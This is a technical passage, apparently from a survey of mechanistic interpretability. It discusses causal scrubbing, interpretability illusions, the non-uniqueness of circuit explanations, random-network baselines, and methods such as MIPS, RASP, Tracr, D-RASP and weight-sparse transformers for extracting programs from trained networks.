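Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a related test, based on substitutions that should not change the network's behaviour. If a neuron holds only s, replacing its activation on the base (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (2, 1, 8), where s is also 3, should leave the output at 6. In the network that adds y and z first, the neuron's value on (2, 1, 8) is 9, so the output becomes 10 and the hypothesis fails.

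Causal scrubbing makes such substitutions throughout the network at once, working backwards from the output. The researcher replaces activations that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs, then measures how much of its performance the network keeps. Redwood Research used the method on induction in a small language model and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

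As Geiger and colleagues point out, causal scrubbing uses the program only to choose which inputs to take activations from, and never changes a variable in the program. It therefore doesn't test whether setting s to 9 has the effect it would have in the program. But it can reveal mistakes that swapping s would not. Suppose a researcher aligns s correctly but wrongly lists the neuron that carries z as irrelevant. Swapping s still gives 12, because the swap doesn't touch that neuron. Scrubbing gives the neuron a random value, and the output changes.

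### A direction that works through an unused route

Even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can come from a pathway that the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that has one input x and three hidden neurons with the values (x, 0, x). The network outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The first neuron is called disconnected because it varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is called dormant because it could change the output but is always 0. Normally, then, x reaches the output only through the third neuron.

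Swapping the value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. For every pair of inputs, the output becomes the source's x, as it would if the direction held x. But the third neuron still holds 1. The output changed because the swap used information from the disconnected neuron to activate the dormant one.

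Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLPs, because an MLP has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its second matrix ignores many combinations of neurons. In GPT-2 small, DAS found an MLP direction that seemed to encode the position of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier circuit analysis had given that MLP a negligible role. To test for an illusion, they removed the part of the direction that the second matrix ignores. This should make little difference to a genuine direction, but here it greatly weakened the effect. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they do not conclude that the method is useless.

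In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks represent information. They argue that the proposed test would even classify the third neuron in the tiny network as an illusion. The part of that neuron's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

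This objection depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales such vectors, and they expect this to strengthen their case. Instead, rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, which removes the objection. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the dormant route, so this network is too simple for judging whether the test works.

Their criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP directions had an IIA of at most 4.2%, compared with about 70% for the direction in the residual stream, so they conclude that DAS had failed to find anything in the MLPs. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much the difference between two logits fell, and it can fall a lot without changing the model's answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives that name.

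They also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may fit only a trivial program that returns the source's answer.

The reply weakens the evidence that this problem had misled anyone in practice, but the tiny network still shows that it can occur. A dormant route is enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but someone who wants to know how the network normally computes should check whether a swap produces activations that some real input would produce. The swap in the tiny network fails this check because no input gives the values (3, 2, 1). In the earlier example with two mixed neurons, the swap produced 9 and −3, which are the network's values for the input (4, 5, 3). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025)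 studies interventions that push activations away from their natural values.

### What it means to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical system carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states were enough, almost every system would carry out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among the system's parts must mirror those in the computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to make this idea exact. Its principle of "no computation without abstraction" is that a system implements a program only if the program is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of variables such as a rotation.

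They start from the view that explaining an outcome means identifying what would have changed it, which is what an interchange intervention tests. This view also gives a clear sense in which activations can represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. In a network that passes the addition test, the activations for s meet all three conditions. They vary with x + y, they affect the output, and after the swap they hold 9 although the x and y in the base add up to 3.

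It is hard to decide how freely researchers may redefine a network's variables to match a program's. Suppose a network computes x + y + z in one step and returns the total, while a separate neuron p holds x + y but affects nothing. A researcher could define the program's s as p, and its z as the total minus p. Setting s to 9 while keeping z at 3 then means setting p to 9 and the total to 12, so the network returns 12, as the program predicts. The program fits even though the network never uses p to compute its output. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with the same structure and acknowledge that many people would deny that it implements the program.

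A rotation of p and the total could not produce this result, which is one reason to restrict the map. Without restrictions, a suitable map exists from almost any large enough network to any algorithm for its task.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even these cases as implementation if the aim is only to explain and control a fixed set of behaviours. But to predict what a network will do with new inputs, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars, the map must pick out variables that the network would also use for those inputs. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps help to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

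### What 85% agreement means

With an IIA of 100%, a program correctly predicts the network's output for every swap tested, though another program might do so too. How good an IIA of 85% is depends on the network's own accuracy. Alpaca got 15% of its prompts wrong, so a program that never makes mistakes wouldn't be expected to score much higher. A program that also predicted Alpaca's mistakes could in principle reach 100%. If a network answered every prompt correctly, an IIA of 85% would mean that the program failed to explain part of the network's behavior.

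An alignment's score also depends on which swaps the test includes. Suppose the program predicts no change in a yes-or-no answer for 70% of swaps. If the network does the task perfectly, aligning the variable with neurons that do nothing would then score 70%. An alignment that scores 85% and gets all of those swaps right has succeeded on only half of the swaps that should change the answer. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of swap would show this.

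An average also doesn't show where the failures are. A program might be right for every price under five dollars and often wrong above that, so a claim limited to prices under five dollars would be exactly true. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing and improving imperfect abstractions, using classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features.

A low score does not prove the program is absent, either. The researcher may have looked in the wrong layer, or the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence.

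An IIA of 85% can justify preferring one program to another that scores 72% on the same test, provided their baselines are similar. It doesn't mean that the program explains 85% of the network, or that it will be right 85% of the time on other kinds of input. Some definitions of approximate abstraction use the largest disagreement instead of the average, which suits someone who needs a guarantee. Under those definitions, a program that fails on 15% of swaps does no better than one that fails on all of them.

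## Whether an internal explanation is unique

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough evidence would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that can pass the tests. A program with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may not be identifiable, because a different program may score just as well.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues show how rival explanations arise in a simple network. The network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If we ablate B by setting it to 0, the circuit through A still gives the right output, and if we ablate A instead, so does the circuit through B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because each has one internal node.

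A different intervention, setting each node to 1 in turn while X is 0, shows which circuit is correct. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the output would be 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both nodes fits the results. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

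### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, counting its low activations as 0 and its high ones as 1. A neuron may allow several readings, depending on the cutoff between low and high. If its activations are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, a cutoff of 0.25 makes it an OR gate and a cutoff of 0.75 makes it an AND gate. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average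 of about 536 each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tried only two formulas but found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, with some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

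Some of these rivals are less different than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit, whose second hidden layer has two neurons that we can call p and q:

| Input | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one reading, the output is 1 whenever p is 0, while in another, q must also be 1. The two readings agree on every input because p and q are never both 0. But an interchange intervention that copies p from a run on 01 into a run on 11 makes them both 0. The first reading then predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so the result would rule out at least one of them.

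Stricter criteria helped only partly. The 159 placements had all passed interchange interventions, and choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues suggest a further requirement, drawn from the theory of causal abstraction, that an explanation account for all of a network's activations and justify leaving any out, but they did not test it. They also computed IIA scores for one variable at a time, so swapping several together might rule out more explanations.

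They found the same problem in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced the layers' behaviour.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

The alignment maps in these experiments were simple, since each variable corresponded to a group of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

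- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give one to each variable of the algorithm and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

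The proof constructs a map that determines the result of every swap. Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and we want to show that it computes s = x + y first. Since no two inputs share the same activations, a map can give every input its own code and store a version of that code in each new coordinate. The coordinate that stands for s then identifies the whole input, so we can read s from it.

Now we swap that coordinate from a run on (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3). No real input produces the resulting combination, so we can define the map to turn it back into any activations not already in use. Our program predicts 9 + 3 = 12, so we choose activations that the later layers turn into 12. For a program that computes t = y + z first, the prediction would be 1 + 12 = 13, and we could define another map with activations that lead to 13. Unused activations never run out, because there are more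 real numbers than any numbered list can contain. Building such a map for each layer in turn completes the proof.

A map like this is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so its perfect score is not evidence of the steps the network takes. The second condition still matters because it can fail. If a layer keeps only x and y + z, even the most flexible map cannot recover x + y.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from reversible neural networks. They used the indirect-object task and open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. At every size, the maps reached an IIA of 100% on models that had random weights and could not do the task.

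This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. It is possible because a swap between two sentences changes the activations even when the variable has the same value in both, so the map may be able to steer the output.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but a flexible enough map will find almost any variable, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

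### Random networks as a baseline

Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can also yield plausible explanations of random networks. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues propose one test for all of them. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1).

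If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If all 20 reach 100%, as untrained models did with the flexible maps, p is 1, so a perfect score on the trained network provides no evidence.

One test compared probes on trained models with probes on 100 random versions of each model. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. Before the first layer, the vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly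 better than the random ones.

A model that fails this test may still contain the information, since random layers preserve much of the information in the words. The test measures what training added, and the choice of baseline determines which part of training it covers. In the experiment on places, for example, the random models kept the trained token vectors, so the comparison measured only what the layers had learned.

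This baseline takes little compute and exposes methods that would produce an explanation for any network, so studies should include it. But it can't distinguish between rival explanations of a trained network, such as the 85 XOR circuits, which all compute XOR perfectly. Few random networks would contain any of them.

### Simpler maps, new inputs and outside theories

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Their results partly support this. The most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the largest Pythia model only began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task themselves. Even very simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation, as the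 159 placements in the XOR network show.

Another reply is to require that a map work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with different names. This is good evidence that the map had memorised something about the names. The choice of new inputs matters, though, because the same kind of map had scored 100% on new sentences with familiar names. The requirement also can't help with XOR, because there are only four possible inputs and researchers have already tested them all.

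Researchers could also take their hypotheses from an established theory, as Salhan and Voudouris propose in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of their examples is a Turkish sound rule, by which "n" becomes "ŋ" (the last sound in "sing") before "g" but not before "d". If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should change "seŋge" to "senge", and switching it on where the rule doesn't apply should change "sende" to "seŋde". A wrong hypothesis would be unlikely to predict such specific mistakes by luck. But this is only a proposal so far, and it also needs a limit on the map, because a flexible enough map could produce the same mistakes in an untrained model. A model may also follow a rule that no linguist has thought of.

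### Reporting the explanations that remain

Joshi and colleagues accept that several explanations often fit the evidence. They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are trying to measure (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that those interventions cannot distinguish (the equivalence class). They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

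The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier still works if a method recovers the model's variables only as linear mixtures of one another. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the right group of dimensions, but not separating them. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual variables.

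This advice discourages claims to have found "the" circuit, though it does not eliminate any rival explanations. After the ablations on the network with nodes A and B, researchers following it would report only that either node is enough to produce the output. The advice is harder to follow in a language model, where researchers can rarely list the whole equivalence class, but they can at least report which rivals they tested and which they did not.

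### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers may be able to tell that two networks work the same way before they know what that way is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It estimates this with a score called congruity:

1. Make several versions of each network by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These changes should not affect how the network does the task.
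2. Take a version of the first network, and check whether its activations are more similar to those of another version of the same network or to those of the second network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both checks n times.
4. Count the number of checks, s, in which a network was closer to its own kind, and calculate 1 − |s/n − 1|.

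Ten rounds give 20 checks. If the networks work differently, each should be closer to its own kind in every check, so s is 20 and the score is 0. If they work the same way, this should happen in only about half the checks, so s is about 10 and the score is about 1.

The task in the first experiment was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, who devised the score, wrote six solutions as transformers and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Four of the solutions sorted the list first, and congruity between different solutions in this group averaged 0.43. Congruity between these four and the two solutions that relied on counting averaged 0.01.

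They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. If this is right, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to learn how the one with 2.8 billion does the task.

The experiment with known solutions is encouraging because the variants had different architectures and weights. The result for language models is weaker evidence. Models in one family share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. Some pairs from different families also had unexpectedly high scores that nobody has explained. The method also needs a circuit to start from and assumes that linear similarity is the right kind, so it has both of the earlier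 problems.

### When several explanations can be true

The last reply is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different terms but make the same predictions. Explanations at different levels can also coexist. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. So a claim about the algorithm may be well established even if a claim about particular attention heads is not.

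This reply is convincing when the explanations agree about everything the user needs to know, which depends on how they differ:

| Difference between two explanations | Where they agree | Whom the wrong one could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Names, such as exchanging 0 and 1 throughout | Every input and every matching intervention | Nobody |
| Equivalent programs, such as adding x + y first or y + z first | Every input to the intact network | Someone who edits or damages the network |
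| A general rule or a memorised table | The inputs in the table | Someone who predicts behaviour on new inputs |
| One route or two | Inputs on which both routes give the same answer | Someone who edits the network or predicts behaviour on new inputs |

An explanation can fit every test and still be wrong. Suppose a spam filter has one node that detects "prize" and another that detects "winner", and it blocks a message if either node is active. If every test message contains both words or neither, the explanation "it blocks messages that contain 'prize'" fits all the tests. But this explanation wrongly predicts that the filter will allow a message that contains only "winner". Researchers could find the mistake without such a message by activating the "winner" node while the filter processes a harmless message, which the filter would then block.

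## Extracting programs and rules from trained networks

Program extraction produces a rule or program that describes a trained network, so researchers don't have to guess an explanation and then test it.

In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published an early method for extracting rules from trained networks. A unit that fires when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold is hard to interpret if every weight is different, so they grouped connections with similar weights and replaced each weight with its group's average. For example, weights of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 all become 2.0. If the threshold is 3.5, the unit fires whenever at least two of the three inputs are active. The extracted rules had this "M of N" form.

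In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles extracted automata from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and uses a vector of hidden activations as its memory. An automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but its memory is one of a finite number of states. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden neuron into a few intervals, treated each cell this produced as a state, and recorded which cell each symbol led to. They then merged states whose differences did not affect the outcome.

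In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced an algorithm that runs a trained network on chosen strings and builds a small automaton that gives the same answers on those strings. It then uses a rough division of the network's hidden activations to search for strings on which the network and the automaton disagree. It found strings that even networks with perfect test scores misclassified.

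An automaton built this way mainly imitates the network's outputs, so it can predict answers and expose errors without matching the network's internal steps. A method that uses only inputs and outputs would give networks A and B the same rule, max(a, b), which doesn't predict that ablating the hidden unit affects them differently. A program extracted from the mechanism can predict the effects of such changes because its variables correspond to activations.

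### From recurrent networks to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which reads programs off small recurrent networks automatically:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data.
2. Simplify its weights, mostly through changes that leave the outputs the same.
3. Group the hidden activations into clusters, and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
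4. Find short formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour in terms of these labels, and write them as Python.

The third step turns continuous activations into symbols. Suppose a hidden neuron only takes values near 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. These values equal 1.5n + 0.2 for n = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the neuron appears to store the whole number n. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Of the two incoming digits and the old carry, if an odd number are 1, the new output bit is 1, and if at least two are 1, the new carry is 1.

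MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had left out tasks that their networks failed to learn, so in all of MIPS's 30 failures, the network worked but MIPS did not extract a correct program from it.

MIPS finds the clusters in the network but partly chooses their labels. For bits, it tries every way of assigning labels to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters can be labelled in 24 ways, some of which divide the same information into different bits. MIPS also explains the simplest network it can train for a task, which may work differently from a larger network that someone already uses.

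### RASP and compiled transformers

Transformers need a different kind of program because they process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and share information through attention. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a language for them called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* explains, RASP has two main types of variable. One holds a value for every position, such as the token or the position's number. The other, a selector, corresponds to an attention pattern and records which positions each position reads from.

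To reverse the word "code", a RASP program numbers the letters 0 to 3 and makes position i select position 3 − i. Copying the selected letters gives "edoc". For words of any length, the program replaces 3 with the length minus 1, and it can find the length by counting the positions picked by a selector that selects every position. Bau Lab's *RASP*, a summary of the original work, reports that the number of heads and layers predicted using RASP for tasks such as reversing and sorting generally matched what trained transformers needed. This suggests that RASP describes well what transformers can compute, but a trained transformer might do the task another way.

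Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It turns selectors into attention heads and operations on single positions into MLPs. The tests of circuit searches on networks with known circuits used this kind of compilation. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a LessWrong post, proposes compiling randomly generated programs and training a model on the pairs of weights and programs to translate weights back into code.

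A translator trained only on compiled networks may fail on ordinary ones. Compiled transformers use "hard" attention, which doesn't spread small weights over many positions as ordinary attention does. They also often have more layers than they need, because Tracr assigns operations to layers using a rule of thumb.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from transformers trained in the standard way. Their language, D-RASP, keeps the softmax attention of a real transformer, so it can represent a network's computation exactly before any simplification.

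The translation begins with the residual stream. At position i, the stream starts as E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where tᵢ identifies the token, pᵢ identifies the position, and E and P are the network's learned tables of vectors. A head in the first layer scores position s by multiplying the streams at i and s with its learned matrices Q and K. The score expands into four terms:

tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tₛ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pₛ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tₛ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pₛ.

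Each term becomes a line of the program. The matrix in the first term has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly the token "3" attends to the token "4". The original matrices Q and K apply to directions in the residual stream, which usually have no obvious meaning.

This expansion requires the network to be linear between its attention patterns and MLPs, but layer normalization is not linear. It subtracts the stream's average and divides by the spread of its values, so the effect of one part depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a learned constant. They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, they require only that the network's answers stay nearly the same. Luca Baroni and colleagues had found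 in 2025 that, with further training, GPT-2 models can work without ordinary layer normalization and lose little performance.

The exact program is far too long to read, at 16,201,616 lines for a network with four layers and four heads per layer. In each layer, every variable gains four new versions as the heads move it between positions, and splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. Each head in the fourth layer needs a line for every pair of the 2,000 variables, which makes 16 million lines across the four heads.

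Huang and colleagues shorten it with causal pruning. They place a trainable gate on each connection and replace whatever a closed gate blocks with a learned constant or with zero. Training minimises

(difference between the original and pruned predictions) + λ × (expected number of open gates),

where a larger λ gives a shorter program. They prune whole components first, then the paths through them, and finally the individual terms of the attention scores, so they never have to write out the full program. A learned constant can't carry information about the particular input, but training chooses it to do as little damage as possible, so this kind of ablation favours short programs.

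Lastly, they try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with primitives, simple operations from a fixed library. One matrix primitive selects the previous position, and another selects positions that hold the same token. One MLP primitive leaves its input unchanged, and another keeps only the largest entry. Only 34% of attention-selection steps, 30% of output steps and 19% of MLP steps in the published programs matched a primitive. Although extraction is automatic, a person has to interpret the other steps from heat maps or sample values.

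A program counts as successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%. An input is a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. This is a strict test for long answers, because matching 90% of 50-token answers would require about 99.8% agreement on each token if errors were independent. Match accuracy measures only outputs, so the evidence that a program describes the mechanism comes from how Huang and colleagues built it. They started with an exact translation of the network's weights and removed parts that made little difference.

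### The copying program

One extracted program copies a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. The input has a start marker, the list and a separator, and the network then has to write the list again followed by an end marker. The program has seven lines, which do the following:

1. Lines 1 and 2 store, at every position, the token just before it.
2. Lines 3 and 4 find the position whose stored token matches the current token, and copy the token at that position. At the separator, they find the position that follows the start marker.
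3. Line 5 raises the logit of the copied token.
4. Line 6 slightly favours the end marker, which wins if nothing else has a high logit.
5. Line 7 turns the logits into probabilities.

For the list 1, 3, 4, 2, this gives:

| Current token | Token the program copies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 1, which follows the start marker | 1 |
| 1 | 3, which follows 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, which follows 3 | 4 |
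| 4 | 2, which follows 4 | 2 |
| 2 | The separator, which follows 2 | End marker, because line 5 favours no token |

The two attention steps form an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models by studying circuits. The method produced the whole algorithm without anyone proposing it first, and all of its matrices matched primitives.

The program also shows that this method of copying must fail when a token appears more than once with different tokens after it. In the list 1, 3, 1, 4, both 3 and 4 follow a 1, so the program cannot determine which to copy. Other networks, trained on lists in which single tokens could repeat but pairs could not, learned programs that use more of the preceding context.

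### Which networks have short programs

Hattie Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues tested whether networks that generalise in this way really contain such programs. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they report the results for the network that generalised best:

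| Tasks | Number of tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Among the languages on which networks generalised, extraction failed for five, and in each case the network needed ordinary layer normalization. These networks may have short programs that D-RASP cannot express, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm.

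The link between generalising and having a short program is strong but not exact. Huang and colleagues retrained the networks for the eight algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds each. Of these 80 networks, at least three yielded programs but did not generalise, and at least three generalised but did not yield programs. They also studied six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. When the programs had to match only on short inputs, they found programs for three of the six. The other three networks apparently used complicated methods even where their answers were right.

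The successful programs were much shorter than the exact translations. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the exact translation had 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network, and pruning reduced both to the same three lines. These lines average all the tokens, use each token's share as its logit, and convert the logits into probabilities. Ten networks trained on this task with different seeds had seven different pruned graphs but only one program. Researchers who compared only the circuits might have concluded that the networks worked in several different ways.

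A program can also cover inputs of different lengths, which a circuit usually can't. A circuit normally connects particular positions in a prompt template, such as the second "John" and the word "to". In the copying task, the next token could come from anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need a connection from every position, and more connections for a longer list. The program replaces these with one instruction that applies at every position, which is possible because an attention head uses the same weights at all positions. Huang and colleagues checked the programs only up to 150 tokens, the longest input their networks could take.

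Their program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how averages can work for strings of any length. It calculates the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. There is exactly one start marker, so dividing by its proportion turns the other proportions into counts, which give the depth. After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the proportions are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The depth is (2/4 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4 = 1, so the string can't end yet.

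### Networks trained to be readable

Some researchers train networks in a way that makes them easier to turn into programs. Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). In their modified transformer, each component reads a few variables with a fixed set of possible values and writes its result to a new variable, instead of adding it to a shared stream. Each attention head reads from a single position. After training, a program converts the network directly into Python. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a later design of this kind, the Discrete Transformer. Because these networks were designed to be converted into programs, the programs can't show how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

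In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with the usual architecture, but after every training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they replaced as many activations as possible with their averages while keeping the task loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At this task loss and others, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

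The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a single number that a component reads or writes. An early MLP flags every opening quotation mark and, in a separate number, records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the flag to find the opening quotation mark, then copies its type to the end of the string. The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was replaced with averages, but removing the circuit severely damaged its performance.

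Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict mistakes. This circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 tokens average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the circuit also helped predict the behavior of models without sparse weights. The D-RASP bracket program avoids this problem by dividing by the start marker's proportion.

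Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In more complex circuits, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The main parts of the closing-string circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit used 9. The bracket circuit's parts had 283, and some components left out of the description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues expect the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

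Models with sparse weights also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that match the best ordinary ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can carry some useful information,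 but the ordinary model may process it differently from the sparse one.

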